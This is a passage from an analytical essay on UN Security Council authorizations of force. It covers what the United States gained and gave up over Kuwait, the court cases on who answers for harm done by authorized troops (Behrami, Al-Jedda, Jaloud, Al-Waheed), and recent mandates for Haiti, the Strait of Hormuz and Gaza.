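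American voters respond to the Council too. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter 2004) studied the jump in a president's approval rating that often follows a military crisis, using American disputes with other states from 1945 to 2001. After controlling for other influences, it found that the Council's support added as many as 9 points. That figure probably rests on few cases, since by Thompson's count the Council adopted only seven resolutions under Chapter VII during the Cold War. The Council is also more likely to support a president whose cause is already popular, and the controls may not remove all of that effect.

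Larger Council majorities seem to win more public support. A 2019 study by Mikulaschek, which Dreher and colleagues cite, found that a unanimous vote raises American support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. This would explain why the United States sought more than the nine votes it needed in 1990.

### The bargain over Kuwait

Thompson lists four costs that a strong state accepts when it goes to the Council: less freedom of action, the work of reaching agreement, delay, and closer scrutiny. He tested his theory on the Gulf War. Applied to Resolution 678, his costs look like this:

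| Cost | What the United States accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of action | "All necessary means" instead of an explicit mention of force, and a purpose tied to Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait | Light during the fighting, heavier when Bush had to decide whether to go on to Baghdad |
| Agreement | Weeks of talks with Moscow and the elected members, favours to several governments, and a vote for a resolution critical of Israel | Moderate |
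| Delay | 47 days between the vote and Iraq's deadline | Light, because American reinforcements were still arriving in January |
| Scrutiny | Reports to the Council | Light, because they described operations that had already taken place |

In return the United States obtained allies, money and bases. More than twenty countries sent military equipment. The allies were militarily more of a burden than a help, and the coalition turned away troops from Bulgaria and Honduras because it could not easily accommodate them. Bush and his advisers wanted the political support, partly because they worried about terrorism against Americans and about smaller countries that had come to resent American interventions.

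Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates gave the United States about $37 billion. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and threatened the other two, so they would almost certainly have paid without a resolution. The $16.5 billion from Germany and Japan is better evidence for the value of a mandate, because their governments had to justify the war to doubtful publics and pledged most of the money after the Council had authorized force. Britain also received about £2 billion from eight countries.

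The effect of authorization on access to bases is harder to establish. Saudi Arabia accepted American troops in August 1990, when the Council had imposed sanctions but had not authorized force. Turkey offers a clearer comparison. Its parliament let American aircraft bomb Iraq from Turkish bases in January 1991, after the Council had authorized force. In March 2003, without a new authorization, a motion to let American ground troops invade from Turkey fell three votes short. The lack of a resolution was one of several reasons, along with public opposition to the war and a dispute over aid to Turkey.

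Thompson presents the Gulf War as a hard test, since the strongest state had the most to lose by sharing decisions. But few governments could defend Iraq's annexation of Kuwait, so the United States would have won considerable support even without the Council. A single case is not enough to separate the effect of the resolution from that of the invasion.

### Approvals, refusals and wars without a vote

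The Council adopted 2,259 (89%) of the 2,530 draft resolutions that Dreher and colleagues collected. Permanent members vetoed 230, and another 41 failed for lack of votes. These figures make refusal look rare, but they cover every subject, from admitting new members to authorizing wars, and leave out drafts that sponsors withdrew or never submitted.

For the use of force, the cases that never came to a vote matter more than the number of authorizations. The United States obtained authorization for Kuwait, Somalia and Haiti, but the data include no refusal for Kosovo or for Iraq in 2003, because no authorization was put to a vote. Thompson wrote in 2006 that the United States had won endorsement from the Council or NATO for virtually every intervention since 1990. Counting NATO's endorsement alongside the Council's is generous, because on his own theory the approval of an alliance of friendly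 states tells outsiders little.

### Restraint and advantage

The evidence supports the conclusions that authorization mildly restrains strong states and that it helps them. These are compatible because, on Thompson's account, approval persuades others only because a state has to give something up to get it. The evidence that authorization helps strong states is better, since it includes aid figures, loan records and approval ratings over half a century. The evidence for restraint comes mostly from individual negotiations, where nobody can be sure what the lead state would have done otherwise.

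The price of Council votes also looks low compared with the return. By Kuziemko and Werker's higher estimate, an elected member gained about $45 million in American aid in a busy year. For ten members that would be $450 million, a small fraction of what Germany and Japan gave in 1991. The actual cost of Resolution 678 was higher, though much of the money went to governments outside the Council.

Payments also weaken the case for restraint. Thompson's theory depends on the Council being a neutral judge, and foreign publics would learn less from its approval if they knew that some members had sold it. Paying through the IMF or the World Bank hides the payment and so protects the value of the vote. However, money was not enough to win a majority in 2003, even though several of the undecided members depended on American goodwill.

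The Council probably restrains a government most when that government needs what approval brings, such as German money, Turkish bases or the consent of a hesitant Congress. Such a government has reason to accept a narrower aim or a later date in return for approval. A government that can fight without this help loses much less by avoiding a vote. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without a route through Turkey and paid for most of the war itself.

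## Who answers for harm done by an authorized force

Governments negotiate the resolution. People whom the authorized troops injure or imprison have no part in the negotiations and can spend years finding someone to sue.

Suppose a soldier from state A wrongly shoots a driver at a checkpoint. State B leads the coalition, and one of its generals commands the force under a mandate to use all necessary means. The driver's family has four possible defendants.

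| Defendant | Likely defence |
|---|---|
| The soldier | Local courts have no power over him. Only state A can try him, and it may decide not to. |
| State A | He was acting for the UN or on state B's orders, or state A's human rights duties do not apply abroad, or the Council had permitted what he did. |
| State B | He was not its soldier. Courts in other countries also rarely hear claims against a state over the conduct of its army. |
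| The UN | It did not command him. It also has immunity in national courts and belongs to no human rights treaty under which individuals can sue. |

The family cannot sue in the International Court of Justice, which hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. State A is the most promising defendant because it has courts, money and authority over the soldier. Its defences raise the questions of attribution (whether an act legally belongs to a state or to an international organization) and whether the Council's permission made the act lawful. Since 2007 European judges have answered both questions in ways that are hard to reconcile.

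### Cluster bombs and a detention in Kosovo

In *Behrami and Behrami v. France and Saramati v. France, Germany and Norway* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights jointly decided two claims arising from the NATO-led force that the Council authorized for Kosovo in 1999.

In March 2000 eight boys in Kosovo found unexploded cluster bombs, left from NATO's air campaign, in hills where France led the international troops. One boy threw a bomb into the air, and it exploded, killing Gadaf Behrami and blinding his younger brother. A French officer admitted to UN police that the force had known about the bombs for months but had not treated them as a high priority. When the brothers' father claimed compensation, the French claims office replied that mine clearance had been the UN's job since July 1999. The UN later told the European Court of Human Rights that its staff could not clear bombs if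 the NATO-led force had not told them where the bombs were.

Ruzhdi Saramati's case was about his detention. Kosovo's Supreme Court ordered his release in June 2001, while he was under investigation for attempted murder. In July UN police arrested him again on the orders of the force's Norwegian commander, who considered him a threat to the force's security. He spent about six months in military detention, under a French commander from October. When his lawyers asked the trial court to free him, it answered that his detention was entirely the force's responsibility.

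The Court asked whether the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command to NATO. It found that the Council had, because the Council had authorized the force explicitly and in advance, defined its tasks precisely enough and required reports. The Court therefore attributed the detention to the UN. It also attributed the failure to clear the bombs to the UN, because it held that the UN's civil administration had taken over supervision of the clearance. The UN had not signed the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court declared both claims inadmissible without deciding whether France or Norway had violated anyone's rights.

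The judges knew that a single permanent member could veto the termination of the Kosovo mandate, but they did not think that this alone deprived the Council of ultimate control. Their reasoning is weak, since three NATO members held that veto.

The Court called delegation "an established substitute for the Article 43 agreements never concluded". It feared that reviewing the conduct of troop contributors would interfere with the UN's central task of keeping the peace. Denmark, Poland, Britain and other governments had warned that states would hesitate to send soldiers if they might be sued. That concern is serious, but the same argument would justify immunity for any government with a good cause. Denmark said the claimants would not be left in a legal vacuum, but it did not name a court or fund they could turn to.

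### The test of effective control

The International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the General Assembly to develop and codify international law, was drafting rules on attribution at the time and completed them four years later. Under Article 7 of its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011), the conduct of troops that a state places at an organization's disposal counts as the organization's act "if the organization exercises effective control over that conduct".

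The test applies to each act separately and depends more on what happened than on what was agreed beforehand. The International Law Commission illustrates this with two UN peacekeeping missions. In Somalia, an inquiry found that several national contingents kept asking their own governments for orders before obeying the UN commander. In Rwanda in April 1994, a Belgian officer in the UN force abandoned a camp where refugees had gathered, and a Brussels court held that he had made the decision for Belgium, not the UN.

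Critics say the European Court cited this test and then applied another one. The Commission remarked that operational control seems more significant than ultimate control, which "hardly implies a role in the act in question". The Council could not have known about Saramati's arrest when the commander ordered it. The Commission also wrote that its articles imply the UN is not responsible for forces that the Council authorizes to act outside the UN's chain of command. In June 2008 the Secretary-General told the Council that the UN's responsibility in Kosovo went no further than its effective operational control.

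*Things Could Only Get Better* (Messineo 2011) traces the Court's reasoning to Sarooshi's book on delegation. Sarooshi had concluded that because the Council must keep authority over an operation it delegates, the acts of authorized forces are normally the UN's. Messineo objects that the Council may have this duty without actually controlling the operation. He also quotes the UN Secretariat's statement that it had always refused claims from operations it did not command, even if the Council had authorized them. The Court had thus attributed Saramati's detention to the UN, which would not accept his claim.

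The critics are right about the test, but a correct application might not have helped Saramati much. The Court found that NATO had effective command, and NATO has not signed the European Convention either. He would have needed the judges to accept that a detention ordered by a Norwegian general could be attributed to Norway as well as to an organization. The Commission allows for such dual attribution, though it expects it to be rare. Messineo offers a simpler route, arguing that authorized troops are never at the UN's disposal, so Article 7 does not apply to them and they remain organs of their own state. The Behrami family had a harder case against France on attribution, because clearing mines was a task of the UN's own administration.

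### British detention in Iraq

Hilal Al-Jedda, who had Iraqi and British nationality, was arrested in Baghdad in October 2004. British forces held him in Basra without charge until December 2007. Britain belonged to the American-led force whose presence in Iraq the Council had authorized in Resolution 1546. Al-Jedda relied on the right to liberty in Article 5 of the European Convention.

When his case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the government argued that the UN was responsible for his detention, as it had been for Saramati's. The Lords rejected this by four to one in December 2007. Lord Bingham thought nobody could realistically say that the UN had effective command and control of British and American forces. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had blamed the UN for the treatment of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison near Baghdad.

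Al-Jedda lost his case even though the detention was Britain's act. The Lords held that Resolution 1546 obliged Britain to intern people where security required it, and that Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter obligations priority over other treaties. The Council's authorization had therefore displaced his right to liberty.

The European Court reversed the second part on 7 July 2011. It agreed that the detention was attributable to Britain, since the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. It noted that the UN mission in Iraq had protested about how often the force interned people. It held that the Council had not required Britain to detain anyone without trial, so the right to liberty still applied and Britain had violated it. The Court awarded Al-Jedda €25,000, with €40,000 towards legal costs of about £86,000. Messineo calculates that if Al-Jedda's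 lawyers had charged the full amount, he would have owed them about €30,000 more than the Court awarded him in total.

The judges distinguished Kosovo from Iraq rather than admit they had been wrong in 2007. They reasoned that Iraq began as an invasion without the UN and that the command had stayed American and British throughout. Lord Rodger, who had dissented on this point in the House of Lords, had already shown that the distinction was weak. In Kosovo, too, governments had gone to war without authorization and then received a mandate for the aftermath, in very similar words. Messineo concludes that *Behrami* is no longer good law for authorized forces, which seems right, though the Court has never expressly overruled it.

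In July 2011, a Dutch appeal court applied the effective control test to troops under UN command. It held the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch soldiers had sent out of their compound at Srebrenica and whom Serb forces then killed. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the result in 2013.

*Jaloud v. the Netherlands*, which the European Court decided in 2014, closely resembles the example of the driver. In April 2004 a Dutch lieutenant fired at a car that drove through a checkpoint in southern Iraq, killing a passenger. The Netherlands argued that its troops served in a division under British command. The judges held that it had kept full command of its own soldiers and had therefore failed in its duty to investigate the death properly. State A cannot easily avoid responsibility by pointing to state B's command, at least if state A is European.

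### Whether "all necessary measures" include detention

Serdar Mohammed's case tested what the Council's permission covers. British troops captured him in Afghanistan in 2010. According to Forces News' *MoD Wins Supreme Court Appeal Over Afghan Detention Policy*, the Ministry of Defence said he had been seen running from an operation and throwing away a grenade launcher and ammunition. The British held him for 110 days before handing him over to the Afghan authorities. The policy of their NATO-led force limited detention to 96 hours, but Britain had adopted its own policy, which allowed longer detention.

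The Council had authorized the force in Resolution 1386 (2001) to take "all necessary measures" to fulfil its mandate, without mentioning detention. Mohammed won in the High Court in May 2014 and in the Court of Appeal in July 2015, according to a timeline in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Al-Waheed and Ministry of Defence*. The appeal judges also looked for a power to detain in the laws of war but found none for a conflict against an armed group on another country's territory, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross case study *United Kingdom, The Case of Serdar Mohammed*.

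In *Abd Ali Hameed Al-Waheed v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the UK Supreme Court heard the cases of two men detained by British forces, one in Iraq and one in Afghanistan. It held by seven votes to two that the Council had implicitly authorized British forces to detain people for longer than 96 hours where imperative reasons of security required it. The majority reasoned that a force told to secure a country against insurgents must be able to hold the ones it captures. It also concluded that Britain was free to depart from the 96-hour limit set by the coalition in Afghanistan, and that the coalition had tacitly accepted this, according to the Law Gazette's *Al-Waheed and another v Ministry of Defence* (2017).

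The government won only in part. The UKSCBlog's *New Judgment* (2017) notes that the majority found the procedures inadequate because they did not give Mohammed the effective way to challenge his detention that Article 5 requires. The same day, the court held in his separate claim for damages under Afghan law that a doctrine called Crown act of state can bar such claims where the government has authorized the conduct as part of a military operation abroad. He therefore had to rely on the Human Rights Act, the British statute that gives effect to the European Convention.

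The ruling is sensible on the power to detain, since soldiers who may kill an enemy fighter should be able to capture him instead. But the Council did not say who could be held, for how long, or who would review the decision, so the ruling leaves those limits to each participating state. It also undermines the assumption of unified command on which *Behrami* rested. If one member of a coalition can set its own rule on detention, neither the coalition's commander nor the Council controls that part of the operation.

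### When the Council authorizes the wrong

Under Article 17 of the Commission's articles, an organization is responsible if it circumvents one of its own obligations by authorizing its members to commit an act that would be wrongful if the organization committed it, and the members commit the act because of the authorization. The organization can be responsible even if the members have broken no obligation of their own.

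If the Council explicitly allowed a coalition to intern people without any review, a detainee could argue under Article 17 that the UN had circumvented its duties under general human rights law by acting through states. The article would not help the driver at the checkpoint, because the Council's authorization does not lead a soldier to fire without good reason, and the Council did not intend him to. The Commission reads "circumvent" as implying an intention to avoid an obligation, which would be difficult to prove against fifteen governments that voted for different reasons.

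Even a strong claim against the UN would have no court to hear it, because the UN's immunity still applies. The articles are also not a treaty. *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations* records that the General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2011.

### What Iraq paid

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to answer for harm in a way that no coalition has. The Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva to run the fund it had promised in Resolution 687. The commission handled claims for direct losses that the invasion and occupation of Kuwait had caused to foreign governments, nationals and companies. A governing council with the same fifteen members as the Security Council ran the commission, and panels of experts assessed the claims.

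The Commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of some $352 billion, and awarded about $52.4 billion to roughly 1.5 million claimants. It dealt first with ordinary people, and those who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed sum of a few thousand dollars on simple proof. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company. The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The Council at first took up to 30% of the proceeds, then reduced the share to 25% in 2000 and to 5% after the invasion of 2003. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, more than thirty years after the war, and the Council closed the Commission the following month.

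The Commission's rules covered losses from military operations "by either side". A foreign resident of Kuwait whose house a coalition bomb had destroyed could therefore claim compensation, which Iraq would pay. Iraqi citizens could not claim unless they also held another nationality in good faith. An Iraqi family that had lost someone in the American bombing of the Amiriyah shelter therefore had no claim against Iraq through the Commission, and no equivalent body existed to hear a claim against the United States.

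Some of this difference is justified. Iraq paid for starting an unlawful war, and it is reasonable to charge an aggressor for damage done while others drive it out. The coalition was fighting lawfully, and the laws of war require compensation only for civilian deaths that result from violations. A fair commission on coalition conduct would have received far fewer claims and made much smaller awards. But the coalition still had duties in how it fought, and nobody outside its governments decided whether it had met them.

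Compensation under Resolution 687 was possible because Iraq had been defeated, the Security Council controlled its oil revenue and no permanent member was willing to protect it. None of these conditions is likely when the defendant is a permanent member that can veto the creation of a commission. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine's supporters had to work outside the Security Council. They set up a register of damage through the Council of Europe in 2023, and in December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention to create a claims commission, but Russia has not agreed to pay.

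### Claims against coalition states

A state could in principle sue a coalition's members at the International Court of Justice for harming its citizens. Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries there in 1999 over a bombing campaign that the Council had not authorized, and the court dismissed all ten cases for lack of jurisdiction. Members of an authorized coalition could raise the same objections to jurisdiction, and the Council's mandate would give them a better defence.

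Individuals have done somewhat better in the courts of the state whose soldiers harmed them. In November 2022 a court in The Hague held that the Netherlands had unlawfully bombed a walled farmhouse in Afghanistan's Chora valley in 2007, when its troops were serving in the force authorized by Resolution 1386, and owed the victims compensation. The judges examined what the Dutch military had known about the building, an inquiry the Kosovo claimants never got.

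Germany's courts reached a different result over a strike near Kunduz in September 2009, when a German colonel in the same force called in American aircraft against two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized. The bombs killed dozens of people, including many civilians. Prosecutors dropped the case against the colonel. Germany paid families about $5,000 each without admitting liability, and in 2016 its highest civil court ruled that German law on official liability did not cover military operations abroad.

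Abdul Hanan, who had lost two sons, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2021 the Court held that Germany had a duty to investigate, partly because it had kept exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its troops in Afghanistan, which protected them from Afghan courts. But the Court also found that Germany's investigation had been adequate, and it ruled against Hanan.

These rulings come from states that belong to the European Convention. The United States, which led the forces in Korea, Kuwait and Somalia, is not a party to it. American law generally bars suits against the government over harm in foreign countries and over combat. American commanders can decide whether to make condolence payments and how much to pay.

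### Inquiries, claims offices and courts martial

Outside the courts, the Council oversees authorized forces mainly through reports. The European Court treated the duty to report on Kosovo as evidence that the Council was in control, but in *Al-Jedda* Lord Bingham answered that "it is one thing to receive reports, another to exercise effective command and control". The reports also seldom cover what happened to a particular person.

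The claims office of the force in Kosovo passed complaints about a national contingent to that contingent's government. Each government judged claims against its own troops under its own rules, and the force's guidelines called this "a purely national matter". In 2003 the force still had no approved policy on paying claims that arose from its operations. The guidelines encouraged fair payment, partly because it would help protect the troops from local hostility. A family could appeal to a commission but had no right to a judge from outside the force.

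As in Korea, soldiers answer to their own state's military law. In Kosovo they were immune from local courts, and requests to lift that immunity went to their national commander. Governments have sought similar protection for the later forces in Haiti and Gaza. A state that takes discipline seriously can still punish its soldiers. In March 1993 Canadian paratroopers serving in the American-led coalition in Somalia tortured and killed a sixteen-year-old, Shidane Arone. A court martial sentenced one soldier to five years in prison, and Canada disbanded the regiment in 1995. The government also appointed a public inquiry but cut it short before it had examined much of what senior officials had done.

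International inquiries can examine a whole coalition, but they depend on its cooperation. A commission set up by the UN Human Rights Council examined twenty NATO air strikes in Libya and reported in 2012 that five had killed 60 civilians. It found that NATO had tried hard to avoid such deaths. The commission could not establish why NATO had targeted some buildings, because NATO did not give it enough information. It had no power to award compensation.

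The fullest recent investigations have been national ones, held years after the events. In 2020 an Australian military inquiry found credible evidence that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghans, mostly between 2009 and 2013, and in 2024 the government made regulations for compensating victims' families. A British public inquiry into similar allegations began hearing evidence in 2023, about a decade after the events. Britain has also made it harder for victims to bring late claims. Under the Overseas Operations Act of 2021, courts must reject most claims over deaths, injuries and human rights violations in operations abroad unless they are brought within six years of the event or one year of the claimant learning the essential facts, whichever is later.

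## After Libya, 2012–2026: Haiti, the Strait of Hormuz and Gaza

Since the Libyan operation of 2011, the Council has not authorized any coalition to fight a government. *Enforcement action by Member States authorized by the Security Council* (2023), published by The Procedure of the UN Security Council, gives the wording of every authorization from Korea to October 2023. The forces it lists after Libya are African and French forces in Mali, African, French and European Union forces in the Central African Republic, and an African Union force in Somalia, all of which supported the recognized authorities against armed groups. Two other measures concerned Libya but did not target its government. In 2015 the Council let states board and seize smugglers' ships on the high seas, provided they first tried in good faith to get the consent of the country where the ship was registered. In 2016 it let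 states remove Libya's chemical weapons in consultation with the Libyan government.

Later authorizations, for Haiti, Gaza and a new African Union force in Somalia, followed this pattern. Gaza is a partial exception because Hamas, the armed group the force is meant to disarm, was also running the territory. Security Council Report's list *UN Security Council Resolutions*, which runs to the end of September 2026, includes no authorization against a government either.

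A host government's consent makes an authorization easier to pass, because Russia and China object most strongly to force used against governments. The host can also end an operation by withdrawing that consent, even if the resolution has no clause allowing it to. Mali's military rulers pushed out French troops in 2022. The following year they demanded that the UN mission leave, and the Council closed it.

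In *Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti as latest Council authorization to States*, Sievers and Daws (2023) count almost forty cases in which the Council has authorized states to take enforcement action. They explain that members choose this method when a situation needs more force than peacekeepers would use, when a country can deploy faster than the UN, or when the host country does not want a UN command.

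### Haiti: a mandate without enough people

Haiti's government asked for foreign help in October 2022, when gangs controlled much of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Another UN force would have been unpopular. UN peacekeepers had brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people, and the UN had claimed immunity when victims sued. The United States and Canada did not want to lead a coalition. In July 2023 Kenya offered 1,000 police officers.

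On 2 October 2023 the Council authorized a Multinational Security Support mission in Resolution 2699, with China and Russia abstaining. The mission was to support the Haitian police and help them guard places such as the airport, ports, schools and hospitals. It could use "all necessary measures" for these tasks, but could help keep public order only through "urgent temporary measures" that were exceptional, limited in scope and proportionate.

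The Council drafted these limits with care, but the mission had no officers in Haiti until June 2024, almost nine months into its twelve-month mandate. A Kenyan court had ruled the deployment unconstitutional in January. The mission never had much more than 1,000 of its planned 2,500 personnel.

In Resolution 2793, of 30 September 2025, the Council replaced the Multinational Security Support mission in Haiti with a Gang Suppression Force of up to about 5,500, which could pursue gangs without waiting for the Haitian police. The Council also allowed the force to help keep order by arresting and detaining people, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026). It stated this power explicitly, whereas British judges had to infer a power to detain in Afghanistan from a resolution's general wording.

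A year later only about 1,500 of the 5,500 had arrived. On 29 September 2026 the Council renewed the mandate until 31 March 2027 in Resolution 2829, by twelve votes to none. China, Russia and Pakistan abstained.

The shortfall comes from the way states supply such a force. When the Council creates a UN peacekeeping mission, every member state owes a fixed share of its cost, and the UN uses this money to reimburse governments that send troops, but no state owes a coalition anything. The 5,500 figure was therefore a ceiling, and how much of the mandate the force could carry out depended on what governments chose to send. Contributors could also change their minds. In February 2025 the UN said that the United States had frozen the remaining $13 million of its contribution to the first mission's trust fund. Since 2025 the Council has slightly reduced the force's dependence on voluntary contributions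 by having a UN Support Office, funded by members' compulsory dues, provide logistics, though governments still volunteer the personnel.

In the renewal debate, as reported by Infobae, the United States argued that the force was beginning to work and was opening roads and neighbourhoods that the Haitian police could not enter. China doubted that an outside force should be the main response and pointed to bad governance, economic hardship and links between parts of the police and the gangs. Russia repeated its doubts about how the force was organized and funded. Pakistan wanted stable funding and a response led by Haitians. Haiti supported the renewal but warned that taking territory from gangs was not enough if public services did not return to it.

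The three governments had good reason to doubt the funding, given how few people had arrived. By abstaining, they recorded their doubts without ending the only foreign force fighting the gangs, much as five members had done over the French operation in Rwanda. Because the term is only six months, China and Russia will soon have another chance to use their vetoes. The longer the force stays, the more Haitians are likely to depend on it.

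Accountability may have become harder. In July 2026 the Haitian government and the force signed an agreement confirming that the force has legal personality, meaning it can have its own rights and duties. In Resolution 2829 the Council encouraged other governments to recognize this status and to grant the force and its personnel the immunities they need. If an officer wrongly shot a Haitian, the victim's family could find that the officer's government blamed the force and that the force was immune.

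### Bahrain's draft on the Strait of Hormuz

In March 2026 Bahrain asked the Council to authorize states to use force against the actions of a functioning government. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February without the Council's authorization. Iran struck back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, attacked merchant ships and reportedly laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. On 11 March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours. China and Russia abstained, allowing it to pass.

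Bahrain then worked with the other Gulf monarchies and Jordan to draft a resolution on the strait. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how the authorization in the draft narrowed over two weeks of talks.

| Stage | What states could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 21 March | Use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open, under Chapter VII | In and around the strait, until the Council decided otherwise |
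| Third revision | Use force, without a reference to Chapter VII | Still under negotiation |
| Fourth revision | Use force | The strait and adjacent waters, for at least six months |
| Compromise that France suggested | Use "all defensive means necessary" | Defensive action only |
| Text of 7 April | Nothing new: the Council "strongly encourages" states to coordinate defensive efforts, including escorts for merchant ships | Efforts "commensurate to the circumstances" |

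The first draft had no end date, so, like Resolution 678, it would have been open to a reverse veto. Britain apparently raised the question of a time limit, but a term of "at least" six months seems to set a minimum rather than an end date.

Like fellow permanent members Russia and China, France resisted. It wanted a strictly defensive mandate and, with Greece's support, blocked a version that Bahrain had hoped to treat as agreed. Bahrain dropped the authorization before the vote on 7 April. Eleven members voted in favour, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and UN Web TV's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records vetoes by China and Russia.

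Russia and China argued that others could still read the draft resolution as approval for force without clear limits, and that it ignored the American and Israeli attack that caused the crisis. According to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said nearly every paragraph contained unbalanced and confrontational elements. Iran's ambassador said the draft was meant "to punish the victim".

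Bahrain's foreign minister, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, replied that the failure showed that states could threaten international waterways without a decisive UN response. JURIST's *UN Security Council vetoes resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused China and Russia of siding with a regime that wanted to intimidate the Gulf into submission. France also regretted the vetoes. IBTimes UK's *Why UN Security Council Failed to Act on Strait of Hormuz* reports that its ambassador, Jérôme Bonnafont, stressed that the measures would have been purely defensive.

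The fear of a hidden authorization had some basis. The Council's blockade resolution of August 1990 had used similar wording, and the American ambassador at the time had read it as permission to use force. In January 2024 the Council took note of the right of states to defend their ships against Houthi attacks in the Red Sea, and American and British forces began bombing Yemen within two days. They claimed self-defence, but the resolution made the strikes easier to defend politically.

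The vetoed draft, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Gulf-led Security Council Resolution on the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), has another weakness. The Secretary-General would have reported every thirty days on Iran's attacks, but no state would have had to report on its own navy's actions.

Even so, the objection was much stronger against the first draft than against the last. The final text described the efforts as defensive, asked participants to obey the laws of war, and reaffirmed states' existing right to defend ships. A government that wanted to attack Iran would have gained little from this text. China and Russia also had less to lose from a closed strait than most countries. Iran was still letting some ships through, and Dunya News (2026) reports that these included vessels linked to China and Russia.

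The vetoes did not stop anyone from fighting, and Waltz told the Council that the United States could continue to act in self-defence and in defence of its allies. The vetoes mattered more to governments that had not decided whether to take part, because they were the most likely to want a mandate. Several American allies had been cautious about joining an operation to reopen the strait, and some had ruled it out. On 2 April Britain had held talks among forty countries about a coalition, and France was planning for a mission once the fighting eased.

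In May, Bahrain and the United States circulated another draft (UN DPPA, 2026). It called on Iran to stop attacking ships in the strait and also dealt with mines and illegal tolls (United Nations, 2026). Security Council Report's list of resolutions for the following months includes no authorization to use force in the strait.

### The vote on Gaza

The Council had given states more authority in November 2025. A ceasefire between Israel and Hamas had taken effect on 10 October under a plan by President Donald Trump. On 17 November the Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2803, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It welcomed a new body, the Board of Peace, as a "transitional administration" for Gaza, and authorized states working with the Board to set up an International Stabilization Force that could use "all necessary measures".

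The Board is not part of the UN. The plan, which the Council annexed to the resolution, names Trump as the Board's chairman. He is also president of the United States, a permanent member of the Council, and neither the resolution nor the plan gives the Council any part in choosing his successor as chairman.

The American delegate told the Council that a vote against the resolution was "a vote to return to war". Supporters also cited the views of governments in the region. Algeria, which often speaks for Palestinians on the Council, pointed to the support of Arab and Muslim countries and expected the force to make a complete Israeli withdrawal possible. Panama's delegate said the perfect was the enemy of the good. Several members voted in favour despite doubts. Pakistan said the United States had left out several important suggestions, including a clear path to Palestinian statehood and clarification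 of the force's mandate, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025).

China called the text "vague and unclear" about the structure and composition of both the Board and the force. It also complained that Palestine was barely visible in the text, that the UN had no effective role, and that the United States had rushed the Council. Russia said the power to enforce peace could turn the force into a party to the conflict, and that none of the likely troop contributors had agreed to this. Its delegate warned that the resolution should not become a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments in Palestinian territory.

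The Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, welcomed the vote, as did Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Yumul and Zhang's *UN chief hails Security Council’s Gaza vote* (2025). Hamas rejected what it called an "international guardianship mechanism" and said it would not disarm, according to European Interest's *Trump’s Gaza plan adopted by UN Security Council*.

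China's complaint about vagueness is fair. The Israeli think tank JCFA also found the framework legally and operationally ambiguous and thought it raised questions about authority and accountability. The case for voting yes was that the ceasefire already depended on the plan and no other government had offered a force.

### Five questions about the Gaza force

The United States started the Gaza operation by writing the peace plan and the resolution and persuading the parties to accept the ceasefire. A year after the Council authorized the operation, no contingent had entered Gaza, whereas in 1990 American troops were in the Gulf months before the Council authorized war.

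Under Security Council *Resolution 2803 (2025)*, the Gaza force deploys "under unified command acceptable to the BoP", the Board of Peace, and operates under the Board's "strategic guidance". The 1945 plan had reserved that role for the Military Staff Committee, but in 2025 the Council gave it to a body outside the UN with an American chairman. States must form the force in close consultation with Egypt and Israel, but the resolution gives no Palestinian body a say over its command.

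The commander, Major General Jasper Jeffers, is American. He told reporters that up to 50 American staff officers had prepared the deployment, with more than 15 from Kosovo, Morocco, Albania, Egypt and Jordan (JNS, *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops*). The United States says that no American forces will deploy to Gaza (Cornwell, 2026, *US general outlines Gaza peacekeeping deployment of 500 troops*). Earlier lead states usually provided both the commander and most of the soldiers, as the United States did in Korea, Kuwait and Somalia, so a bad order mainly endangered their own citizens. In Gaza an American general will command soldiers from smaller countries.

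The Board must also give the Council a written progress report every six months, so members can expect about four before the mandate ends. The Council required monthly reports for the NATO-led force in Bosnia in 1995. The Board's senior official for Gaza, Nickolay Mladenov, has briefed the Council by video, but the resolution does not provide for independent monitors of the force.

The end date is the strongest part of the resolution. The authorization for both the Board and the force expires on 31 December 2027 unless the Council acts, so no permanent member has a reverse veto. But any renewal of the force must be "in full cooperation and coordination" with Egypt, Israel and the other states still working with the force. A strict reading would let Israel, which is not a member of the Council, obstruct a renewal the Council wanted. The Board can also give up its mandate early. Arab News reports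 that on 24 November 2026 Mladenov warned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that the Board would do so if Israel did not keep its commitments.

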